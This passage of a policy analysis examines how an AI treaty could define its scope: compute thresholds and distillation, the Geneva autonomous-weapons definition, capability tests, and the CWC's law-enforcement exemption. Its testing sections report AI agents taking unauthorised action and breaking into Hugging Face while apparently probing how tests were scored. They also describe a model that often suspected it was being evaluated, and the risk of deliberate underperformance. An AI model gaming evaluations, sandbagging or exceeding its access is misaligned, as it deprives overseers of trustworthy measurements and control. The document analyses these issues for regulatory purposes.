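Little of this computation would count toward a threshold, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a pretrained student model with 8 billion weights is trained on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Writing an answer takes about a third as much computation per weight as training on it. If the teacher is the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, producing the answers takes another 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.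 The total of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP is about an eighth of the amount at which monitoring begins under the Scher draft. The teacher's own training took about 2,700 times as much, and none of that is included in the student's total.

The student model usually doesn't match the teacher, especially on subjects that the answers didn't cover. A dispute between the United States and China centres on how much a company can gain this way. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

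Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. It also cited an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its own account, and outsiders can't check either one without knowing what the Chinese companies trained their models on.

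If the American official is right, a treaty limit on training runs would not cover the main way that followers catch up with leaders. If distillation is only one factor, the limit would still slow followers down.

A drafter could try to fix the count by adding the teacher's training computation to the student's. A student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would then count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. But so would a hobbyist's model that had learned from a few hundred chatbot answers, and probably any model trained on recent web pages, since many contain chatbot-written text. The treaty would have to set a minimum share of teacher-written text, and somebody would have to measure it. The EU counts the computation used to produce synthetic text but not the training of the model that produced it. This rule is easier to administer but misses most of what the student gained.

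The duty could also go to the company that runs the teacher, since it can see who is sending millions of questions. The closest existing idea is an identity check on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, which Ansari considers technically straightforward for a single provider. The check is weak unless providers coordinate, because a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the work over several others. A distiller could likewise spread its questions over several accounts or teachers. If the teacher's weights are public, no company can see the questions.

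A rule against distilling a competitor's model would help American companies commercially, whether or not the student model was dangerous, because they own most of the teacher models that Washington wants to protect. China would have good reason to call such a rule a trade measure. It might accept a narrower rule that applied equally to every model above some level of danger, whoever trained the teacher.

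### Ability gained without a training run

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights. It can compute for longer before answering, and the user chooses how long for each question, after a regulator has already classified the model. Developers can also divide a project among many copies of a model running as *agents*, programs that carry out tasks step by step. If the work divides neatly, a thousand copies can do as much in one day as a single copy does in nearly three years. The training total stays the same however many copies run. The Scher draft would let people keep using existing models, so a monitored data centre could run such a group without breaching the training limits.

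Running a model can also become part of training it. A developer may have a model attempt a problem many times, then train it on the successful attempts. Erben and colleagues point to self-play, in which a game-playing program such as AlphaZero improves by competing against itself, and note that similar methods are now used with language models. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary service to customers. That computation becomes part of training only when the developer uses the results to update the model's weights.

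This complicates inspections. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. A data centre that produced attempts for later training would not need to disguise its work, because it would be running an existing AI.

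New kinds of AI could make the definition even harder to apply. One system might keep its weights fixed and store what it learns as notes to consult later, so it would improve without training in the draft's sense. Another might adjust its weights continuously as it works. That would be training, but the run would never end, so inspectors would have no final total to compare with the limit.

The Scher draft's main prohibition avoids these problems because it defines superintelligence by what a system could do, regardless of how it gained that ability. A system that learned by taking notes would be as illegal as one that learned by training. The difficulties are in the parts of the draft that inspectors would enforce day to day. The CWC's difficulties with microbes are likewise in the parts that inspectors enforce, not in its main prohibition.

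### Model, system, developer or research

One response to these difficulties is to attach the rules to something other than a model, but each alternative has its own counting problems.

The best reason to regulate the *model* is that a few companies train the strongest models and thousands of others build products on them, so one rule reaches all those products at once. The rule can also apply before a model exists, which matters because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But it misses whatever happens after the model is made, such as running it for longer, combining agents into groups or making small modifications. It also gives companies a reason to argue about where one model ends and the next begins.

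Rules for the *system* apply to what does the harm, so they can distinguish a homework helper from a more dangerous product built on the same model. They can also cover a thousand agents as a single system. The Council of Europe's convention uses the system as its unit. But systems change whenever someone adds a tool, so deciding what counts as new is even harder for systems than for models. A rule for systems would also come too late for a frontier model that escaped human control during testing, before the company had built any product around it.

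Rules that apply to the developer rather than the model avoid much of this problem. A company can split a training run, rename a version or move computation from training to use, but it can't easily hide thousands of employees and a large electricity bill. If it must protect its weights, report incidents and assess the risks of everything it builds, nobody needs to decide which model a given calculation belonged to. Supervisors treat large banks in much the same way, assessing the overall condition of the institution rather than each loan on its own.

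California's SB 53 adds a revenue test, but it still identifies developers by the size of their models, so the counting problem remains. Revenue is also a poor guide. A military laboratory has none, and a small company that modifies a powerful open-weight model may have very little. A large company could also move its riskiest work to a separate firm, unless the law counted affiliates together.

The largest unit a treaty can limit is the country. The CWC limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, however many laboratories share it. An AI treaty could likewise limit each country's total training computation, and inspectors would not have to decide whether two runs were really one. But a government could use the entire allowance on a single enormous model, so the treaty would still need a limit on individual runs. The total would also have to be large enough for all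 the harmless training that a country's companies do.

The case for regulating research is that the other rules all depend on AI methods staying roughly as they are. Scher and colleagues argue that AI could keep improving through better algorithms and software even if nobody trained a large model again. Research could produce better ways to distil models, coordinate agents or use computation when answering, as well as a new kind of AI. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as training, and they add that the restrictions could expand later.

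This goes further than the weapons conventions. The BWC and the CWC forbid states to develop weapons, but neither lists research among the forbidden acts. The boundary between research and development has always been vague, which leaves room for the defence work on toxins that worries Crowley and Dando. For AI the boundary would be vaguer still, because a researcher can often test a new training method by making a small version of the forbidden product on a few chips.

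Research is also the hardest thing to inspect. There is no stock to weigh and often no large machine to find, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods. These depend on people being able to speak freely, so they work worst in the countries that others will most suspect. Much of the research also improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more capable, and an official would have to decide which of these the researcher was working on. Even a perfectly enforced restriction would not affect methods that are already public, such as basic distillation.

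## Defining by capability or function

A treaty can also define the systems it covers by what they can do, regardless of how developers built them or for what purpose. Unlike a compute threshold, this kind of definition could cover a small model with a dangerous capability and exclude a very large one without it. Governments have jointly negotiated one such definition for an AI-related technology, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

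Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. For years its members could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The most common definition came from a 2012 US Defense Department directive, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. It covered any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". ASIL (2025), a briefing from the American Society of International Law, still found no consensus definition. The group adopted one on 4 September 2026.

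### The Geneva definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in paragraph 25 of the group's report. Aurel Sari analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

| Words of the definition | Effect |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | The system may be spread over several machines, such as a drone, a distant sensor and the software that links them |
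| "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The system must be able to do all three, but does not have to be doing them |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Equipment that can only jam or damage other machines is left out |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | A drone whose pilot picks each target is left out |

Three subparagraphs qualify this sentence. Under the first, a system is still covered if people have set only the characteristics of its potential targets, but not if they have chosen a specific target or group of targets. Under the second, a system that can kill is still covered even when used only to injure people or destroy objects. The third leaves states free to agree on something different later.

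The word "capable" has the widest effect. Shortly before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how members understood it. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the definition does not depend on a system's primary function or on the purpose its makers designed it for. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but had not adopted them. An automatic gun that an army buys to shoot down incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 if it can also lock on to a manned aircraft and fire without an operator, even if the army never uses it that way. The general purpose criterion, by contrast, does depend on purpose, so a laboratory's ricin is lawful as long as its purpose and quantity are.

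Sari thinks the first phrase has made the definition harder to apply. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which implied that the weapon needed them to work. A military weather station would not have counted as part of a missile battery that uses its data, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new words, "operating together", mean the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and whichever launcher is nearest may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which machines make up the weapon. Armies might have to carry out the legal review required for new weapons on ordinary sensors, just because they could feed data into an attack. Regulators have the same difficulty with AI systems, which also change whenever someone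 connects another tool.

### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" is in the group's mandate, but the law of war protects people from injury as well as death, and it protects civilian objects too. In September 2025 the chair's draft stated that "lethal" referred to the capacity to cause death to a person, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks. The chair later removed that explanation, as the next volume of the Reaching Critical Will report records. The main sentence of the draft of December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not mention death at all. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

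The argument resumed on 31 August 2026, at the start of the final session, when South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" or similar words to the main sentence, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that lethality was an important part of the mandate and that the addition would answer other delegations' concerns without upsetting the compromise. Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war. New Zealand feared that the addition would make the definition too narrow or contradict the second subparagraph, and Ireland also opposed it.

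The final text mentions loss of life, so South Korea's side got most of what it wanted. The chair limited the effect by stating that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement. A drone that can kill therefore counts even when it is used to destroy an empty truck. A device built only to disable people is a harder case. Its makers would say it cannot kill, but the result depends partly on the victim, which is Coupland's objection to calling incapacitating chemicals "non-lethal". The CWC avoids that argument by covering chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation or permanent harm as well as death.

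### "Identify", "select" and "engage"

Because a system must be able to do everything the definition lists, each extra verb narrows the definition. The American definition of 2012 had only "select" and "engage". When the chair put "identify" back into the Geneva text, he added a subparagraph to answer the worry that the definition would cover fewer weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, avoids the problem by treating searching, detecting and identifying as parts of selecting.

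Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how much a person has already decided. If an officer tells a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley, paragraph 25 covers the drone, because the officer has set a class of targets and the drone identifies which objects belong to it. If the officer has found a particular tank column and sends the drone against it, the paragraph does not apply, because the officer chose the group. The chair gave almost the same example as the tank column, "a particular formation" that the personnel had identified.

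Germany wanted a broad definition. Its delegate noted that some other delegations feared that excluding fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance after launch, would make it too narrow. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. Its delegate argued that an operator's judgement about a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. For example, a tank column will probably be unchanged when a missile reaches it two minutes after launch, but ambulances may have joined it by the time a drone has circled for ten hours. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland, Panama and Nigeria supported the idea, while Germany thought it might answer the concern about fire-and-forget weapons but was still studying it.

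Delegates also argued about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets", which implies that a person has picked every member of the group. The chair's "specific group of targets" could be read as letting the system choose within the group. The paragraph kept the chair's wording. He also stated that people must have determined the group themselves, but that statement is only in the record, so a government could dispute it in later negotiations.

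The definition also leaves out software that only advises. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, the draft would not have covered AI systems that suggest targets to commanders, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted wording appears to exclude them too, since a person still orders the strike. Someone who approves a long list of suggested targets in a few minutes may exercise little more judgement than someone who launches an autonomous drone, but only the drone meets the definition. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding is that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI. That would cover much more, but nobody has drafted it as a definition.

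### Human control

The words "without intervention" do not specify which intervention counts. The December draft referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. The adopted sentence omits that phrase, so a commander might argue that launching the weapon was itself an intervention. The first subparagraph rules out much of this argument, because setting the characteristics of targets is not enough to take a weapon out of the definition.

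The group's separate rules on use set out how much control people *must* keep. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested measures such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. States disagree more about these rules than about the definition. Türkiye stated for the record that the rules do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that each state should decide the form of control for itself, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

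This separation made a broad definition easier to accept, because a weapon can be covered and still be lawful. States including Germany, Ireland and Panama had good reason to want a broad definition, since none of the report's safeguards apply to a weapon outside it. States that wanted a narrower one probably had existing weapons in mind, such as missile defences and fire-and-forget missiles.

The broad definition came with weak rules, as in the Council of Europe's convention. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it, but objected that the text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The chair had also dropped a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the rule restored because an autonomous weapon is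 more likely to misjudge objects that are only temporarily military, such as a civilian bus that soldiers used for a day. After the session, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible, had proposed negotiations leading to a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries wanted a draft a year earlier. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

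The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from major military powers including the United States and Russia prevented one. The parties agreed by consensus that the expert group should spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument, and they will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the states whose opposition weakened the agreement. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

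### Definition or political will

Governments that oppose a treaty often say that nobody can define what it would ban. The Geneva talks are a rough test of that explanation. The group settled on a definition in September, and the parties did not vote down any part of it in November, but they still did not agree to negotiate.

The main opponents' objections also stayed the same. In March, while the wording was still in dispute, ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they thought existing law was sufficient. Russia repeated that position in September, a week after joining the consensus on the definition, and again in November. The United States favoured voluntary norms throughout.

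Most of the other parties were ready to start with an imperfect definition. Ireland's delegate called it futile to search for a watertight definition before negotiations, and Bangladesh's said that starting soon mattered more than perfect wording. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's drafts. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of the membership, which would have been enough to open treaty talks under a majority rule.

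So the main obstacle to a mandate was a lack of political will. The definition is still not settled, because states accepted it when doing so committed them to nothing. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph was descriptive and created no new obligations, and it still opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiation, and they will be harder once the answers could require a government to give up a weapon. This experience suggests that willing governments can begin an AI treaty with a working definition, and that a better definition will not persuade unwilling governments to join.

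### Red lines for general-purpose models

A drafter can describe the one function of an autonomous weapon, but a general-purpose model has thousands of functions, most of them harmless. A capability rule for such models therefore has to name the dangerous ones. Rules of this kind are often called *red lines*.

Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines for AI at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under their proposal, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the BWC or the CWC. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

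The argument for applying such lines to models as well as products is that a model acquires its abilities in training and every system built on it inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that these abilities may not be visible from any single application. A regulator who examined only a homework app could miss that the model inside it can write attack software.

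The lines are easier to test than the Scher draft's definition of superintelligence, since testers can give a model a hacking task on a closed network. But the wording doesn't settle how to judge whether a model "substantially" helps a would-be weapon maker. Testers need to know what the same person could do with a textbook and a search engine. They also need to decide how skilled that person is, because advice that is useless to an expert may be decisive for a student.

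### Turning a red line into a pass mark

A phrase such as "able to carry out damaging cyberattacks" becomes enforceable only when a law fixes how to measure it. The law must specify a test, the conditions for running it, a score, and a consequence for reaching that score. The conditions matter as much as the score because a model usually does better with more attempts, more computing time and better tools. A developer that chooses the conditions can choose ones that give a low result.

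Chance can also affect whether a model falls under a treaty. Suppose a treaty restricts any model that solves at least half the tasks on a 200-task hacking test, and a certain model would solve 52% of such tasks in the long run. Its score on a single test would typically vary by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so about 28% of the time it would score below 50% and go unrestricted. If the developer could test it on five different versions and submit only the lowest score, it would go unrestricted about four times in five. A treaty would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and count all of them. It could also set the threshold below the level that worries people, to leave a margin for error.

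The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by capability, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", but sets no test score. No test measures "competently" or "wide", which is one reason the Commission uses an indicative amount of computation instead. The act defines its higher category by comparison with the most advanced models. A red line against helping to make a nerve agent needs a fixed threshold, because the danger to the public does not shrink when other models improve.

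### Who would measure

The developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a bad test result. An outside body doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it needs access to the model, skilled staff and the right to act on what it finds. Few governments have given any outside body all three.

Schwab and colleagues reviewed rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents, where precise wording has the fewest consequences. Prohibitions dealt with what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to carry out evaluations, and almost no evaluation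 body had the power to act on its results.

The survey is a working paper, and it deliberately leaves out the United States and China, where companies train the most capable models. Countries without such companies have less reason to write tests for these models. Still, the result suggests that a treaty based on capability would have little national law to build on. Rules about conduct are more common, probably because police and courts already know how to apply them. But Schwab and colleagues point out that these rules can be enforced only after harm has occurred.

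Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. In OpenAI's case, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. A treaty that required tests of hacking ability would need rules for containing those tests, much as laboratories need rules for handling the toxins they study.

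### Models that consider whether they are being tested

A test is useful to a regulator only if the model performs in it as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model chooses to behave. Anthropic has acknowledged that such suspicions make a model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

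The 96% figure is most damaging to rules about conduct, such as a ban on systems that resist being shut down, because a model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave differently when it believes nobody is checking. For rules about ability, the problem arises only if the model deliberately underperforms. The figure does not show that this happened, since a model can recognise a hacking test and still try its best. But a low score is weaker evidence of low ability when the model can recognise the test. A chemist testing for ricin does not have this problem, because ricin cannot recognise a test and change its behaviour.

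### Tests that wear out

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

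A time horizon would make a better legal limit than most test scores because it has no ceiling and non-specialists can understand its unit. At the present pace, though, models would reach a limit of 160 hours, about a month's work, in only nine months. Mismeasuring the horizon by a factor of two would move that date by 3.6 months. Measuring longer horizons also requires longer tasks, and someone has to devise them, find out how long skilled people take, and judge the results. Checkable answers become rarer as tasks get longer and more like real research, so the measurements become less certain as models approach the limit.

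### Scores that a developer can lower

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

One advantage of capability tests is that they reflect the effect of filtering the data, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A compute threshold would have registered almost none of this change, because filtering need hardly alter the amount of training. A rule based on test scores would therefore reward developers for this kind of work.

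It also shows that the filtering may achieve little. A model that still solves four-fifths of the tasks is very capable at hacking, and most of that ability presumably came from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. If a treaty had set its threshold at 85%, the filtering would have taken the model out of scope even though it was still far more capable than its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights in November, so other people can train the model further, and its score at release is a weaker guide to what later versions can do.

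### Using tests alongside other triggers

Defenders of capability rules can accept all of this and still reply that ability is what makes a model dangerous, while computation, lists of techniques and company revenue are only stand-ins for it. A FLOP threshold has its own errors, and it drifts because it does not measure ability. Tests are also more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a well-defended network in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, or may have had poor tools, had too few attempts or deliberately underperformed.

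A scope clause can use that difference by letting a test bring a model into scope but never take it out. A compute threshold would apply before training, when no test is possible, and would decide which models developers must have tested. A high score would add duties or bring in a smaller model that the threshold missed. The European Commission's power to classify smaller models as posing systemic risk already works this way, although a provider whose model is above the EU's threshold may still try to argue that it should be exempt from that classification.

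Combining the two triggers would catch more dangerous models than either alone, but also more harmless ones, so the combination suits duties to test and report better than a ban. It would still miss a small model that nobody thought to test. If a developer trains a model below the threshold and publishes its weights the day training ends, its dangerous capabilities might be discovered only when someone uses it to attack a network.

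## Exemptions: incapacitants, law enforcement and their AI counterparts

A ban that depends on purpose is only as strict as its list of permitted purposes. The CWC permits four, and the last, in Article II(9)(d), is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Governments disagree about what this phrase allows, whereas disputes about the other three purposes have mostly been about facts, such as whether Syria's ricin really was for medicine.

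### The bargain over tear gas

Tear gas is a toxic chemical under the CWC, because the definition includes chemicals that incapacitate people only temporarily. Without an exemption, police who fired it at a riot would be using a chemical weapon. The treaty therefore has a category of *riot control agents*, which are chemicals not listed in its schedules that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Police may use them, but Article I forbids states from using them "as a method of warfare". In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples Ukraine had collected from a trench at the front contained CS, a common tear gas.

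Soldiers may fire explosive shells but not tear gas, mainly because of the risk of escalation. Troops under a gas attack can't tell which gas it is and may reply with something worse. Malcolm Dando's *The Danger to the Chemical Weapons Convention from Incapacitating Chemicals* (2003) describes how this argument shaped the treaty. Several negotiating states, including allies of the United States, saw riot control agents as a large loophole and wanted the treaty to class them as chemical weapons. The United States held that they were not chemical weapons because they do not kill. In 1975 President Gerald Ford had renounced most uses of them in war but kept exceptions, for instance where fighters are mixed with civilians.

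In the early 1990s both sides wanted a treaty but neither would give up its position, so they settled on the phrase "method of warfare" and left it undefined. Ernest Harper, a US Marine Corps major whose article Dando draws on, thinks they made it ambiguous on purpose. The disagreement then continued over how to apply the treaty. The US Senate approved the convention in 1997 on terms that kept Ford's exceptions, although the convention allows no reservations. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that he and his top commander had spent an hour or more trying to write rules for the use of riot control agents.

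### Two readings of "law enforcement"

On the narrow reading of Article II(9)(d), police may use riot control agents and no other toxic chemicals. The treaty carefully defines these agents and requires each state to declare which ones it holds. That would make little sense if police could also stock stronger chemicals that states did not have to declare.

On the broad reading, police may also use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents. The word "including" makes riot control one example of law enforcement among several, and the paragraph doesn't mention riot control agents. Some countries also execute prisoners by lethal injection, which is law enforcement with a toxic chemical that is plainly not a riot control agent, so the narrow reading would make those executions a breach of the CWC. The only express limit Dando finds is that police may not use Schedule 1 chemicals.

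Even under the broad reading, the type and quantity of the chemical must be consistent with law enforcement, but the treaty doesn't explain which types are. In 1994 an editorial in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* warned that the wording had created an ambiguity "in the heart of the Convention" that might eventually let in new chemical agents. Three years later, US Navy lawyers reviewed proposals for weapons that would sedate people. They concluded that the limits of the law enforcement purpose were unclear and "will be determined by the practice of states", which means that the first government to use such a weapon would help to decide whether it was legal.

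### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002 about fifty Chechen militants with explosives took the audience of a Moscow theatre hostage. Dando, writing five months later, put the number of hostages at over 700, while Crowley and Dando give more than 900. On the third day, after two hostages had died, Russian forces pumped a gas into the building to knock out everyone inside, and then stormed it. All the militants died, and so did more than 120 hostages, or between one in eight and one in six. Many others went to hospital, and some still have health problems.

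Russia's health minister identified the gas only as a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that hospitals use in anaesthesia. Medical reports supported this, because a drug that reverses opioids helped the victims. Ten years later, scientists at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, found traces of two drugs of the fentanyl family on survivors' clothing and in one survivor's urine.

The minister blamed the deaths on the hostages' weakened state after three days of captivity. That may have contributed, but hostages in a long siege are always weakened. The basic difficulty is controlling the dose. The concentration of a gas varies from one row of seats to the next, and the amount that makes one person unconscious may stop another from breathing. Doctors in operating theatres watch each patient for this reason.

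The militants could have killed everyone in the building if they had set off all their explosives, so the Russian operation can be called a success, as Dando acknowledges. It is harder to defend legally. The gas does not fit the definition of a riot control agent, because its effects did not pass soon after exposure ended. Its use was therefore lawful only if the broad reading is correct and a gas that killed so many hostages was of a type and quantity consistent with rescuing them.

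No OPCW body has ruled on either point. Russia's health minister insisted that the operation had not violated the convention, and the US president blamed the hostage-takers. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use gas, but held that Russia had planned the rescue and medical care badly and had failed to investigate properly. The court was applying human rights law, so its judgment did not settle what the CWC permits. If state practice sets the limits, as the Navy lawyers thought, the lack of a ruling probably made the broad reading easier to defend.

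### From American research to the 2021 decision

According to Crowley and Dando, the United States also researched chemicals that act on the central nervous system, for both police and military use, on and off from the 1970s to the early 2000s. A 2000 study by a group close to the Pentagon's office for non-lethal weapons identified several sedatives as suitable for immediate consideration. Scientists were meanwhile learning to aim drugs at particular receptors in the brain, and Dando feared that governments would conclude they could soon develop a safer gas.

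Crowley and Dando found no evidence that this research led to a weapon. The United States renounced the development, stockpiling and use of such weapons in 2013 and again in November 2021. But a renunciation binds only the government that makes it, and that government can reverse it on its own. Russian scientists have continued to publish research on drugs that could have weapons uses.

In January 2021 Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues, in *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19*, urged CWC parties to adopt national moratoria on these weapons until the OPCW settled the question. The OPCW partly settled it that December, when the annual conference of CWC parties decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the aerosolised use of CNS-acting chemicals is "understood to be inconsistent" with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

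The decision removes only one class of chemical, delivered in one way, from whatever Article II(9)(d) allows, and it doesn't settle which of the two readings of that paragraph is correct. It doesn't affect execution by injection or chemicals that disable people without acting on the central nervous system. But under the general purpose criterion, once spraying a sedative on a crowd is no longer a permitted purpose, a stock that police keep for it is a chemical weapon.

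### Russia's objection

Russia set out its objections in March 2021, when the OPCW's Executive Council discussed a draft. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, called the proposal "a pig in a poke" in his *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2021). His main argument was that the draft would create new obligations, since states would have to change their laws, and that new obligations have to go through Article XV, the convention's amendment procedure, even if the text is called an "understanding".

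Shulgin also objected that the draft neither defined nor listed the chemicals it covered, so nobody could tell how many there were. He expected problems for the trade in medicines, which might come to need export licences. He argued that CNS-acting chemicals were not chemical weapons, because the convention names chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard, and does not name these drugs.

The last argument is wrong, because the CWC's schedules do not define chemical weapons. The complaint about definition is stronger, since caffeine and alcohol also act on the central nervous system. But the decision concerns only aerosols used for law enforcement. The convention separately permits medical uses, such as giving a patient an inhaled anaesthetic before surgery.

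The procedural objection is the serious one. By Shulgin's own account, the sponsors replied that the text would add no obligations and leave other permitted uses alone. The reasoning is that the exemption for every permitted purpose has always depended on the type and quantity of the chemical. If nobody can control the dose of an airborne sedative, that type of chemical was never consistent with law enforcement, and the decision only puts this in writing. This reply works well if the broad reading was always subject to a strict test of type, but it is a weaker answer to a government that honestly read the text otherwise in 1993 and then lost a vote about its meaning.

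The legal force of the decision is therefore uneven. The conference may decide questions within the scope of the convention by a two-thirds majority of those voting if it can't reach consensus. Supporters cast 89% of the votes but were only 44% of the 193 parties. General treaty law gives great weight to an interpretation that all the parties agree on. But in its 2014 ruling on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice declined to count majority resolutions as agreements of that kind when Japan had not supported them. Russia can make the same argument about this decision. The OPCW's staff work under the conference's direction, so they would presumably apply the understanding in an investigation even if Russia rejected it.

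The undisputed part of the exemption, which covers riot control agents, has also grown. Companies now market water cannons, multi-barrel launchers and drones that can spread these agents over wide areas. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in February 2023 that such systems increasingly resemble military equipment and could disperse other chemicals, according to Crowley and Dando. Shang and colleagues want the OPCW to decide which delivery systems the convention prohibits. Without such a decision, an exemption for one mild substance can give manufacturers a lawful market for equipment that could also deliver a more harmful one.

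### Security, defence and policing in AI law

AI agreements also have permitted purposes, and the largest are defence and national security. The Council of Europe's convention excludes matters of national defence entirely. A party may also choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and its democratic institutions.

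The second exemption has conditions, but no outsider can enforce them. The parties' conference can make recommendations about interpretation and help to settle disputes amicably. LexBlog, which publishes commentary by lawyers, considers enforcement against a party unlikely. A government could class a system for monitoring journalists as a security matter without having to tell the other parties, whereas CWC parties at least have to declare which riot control agents they hold.

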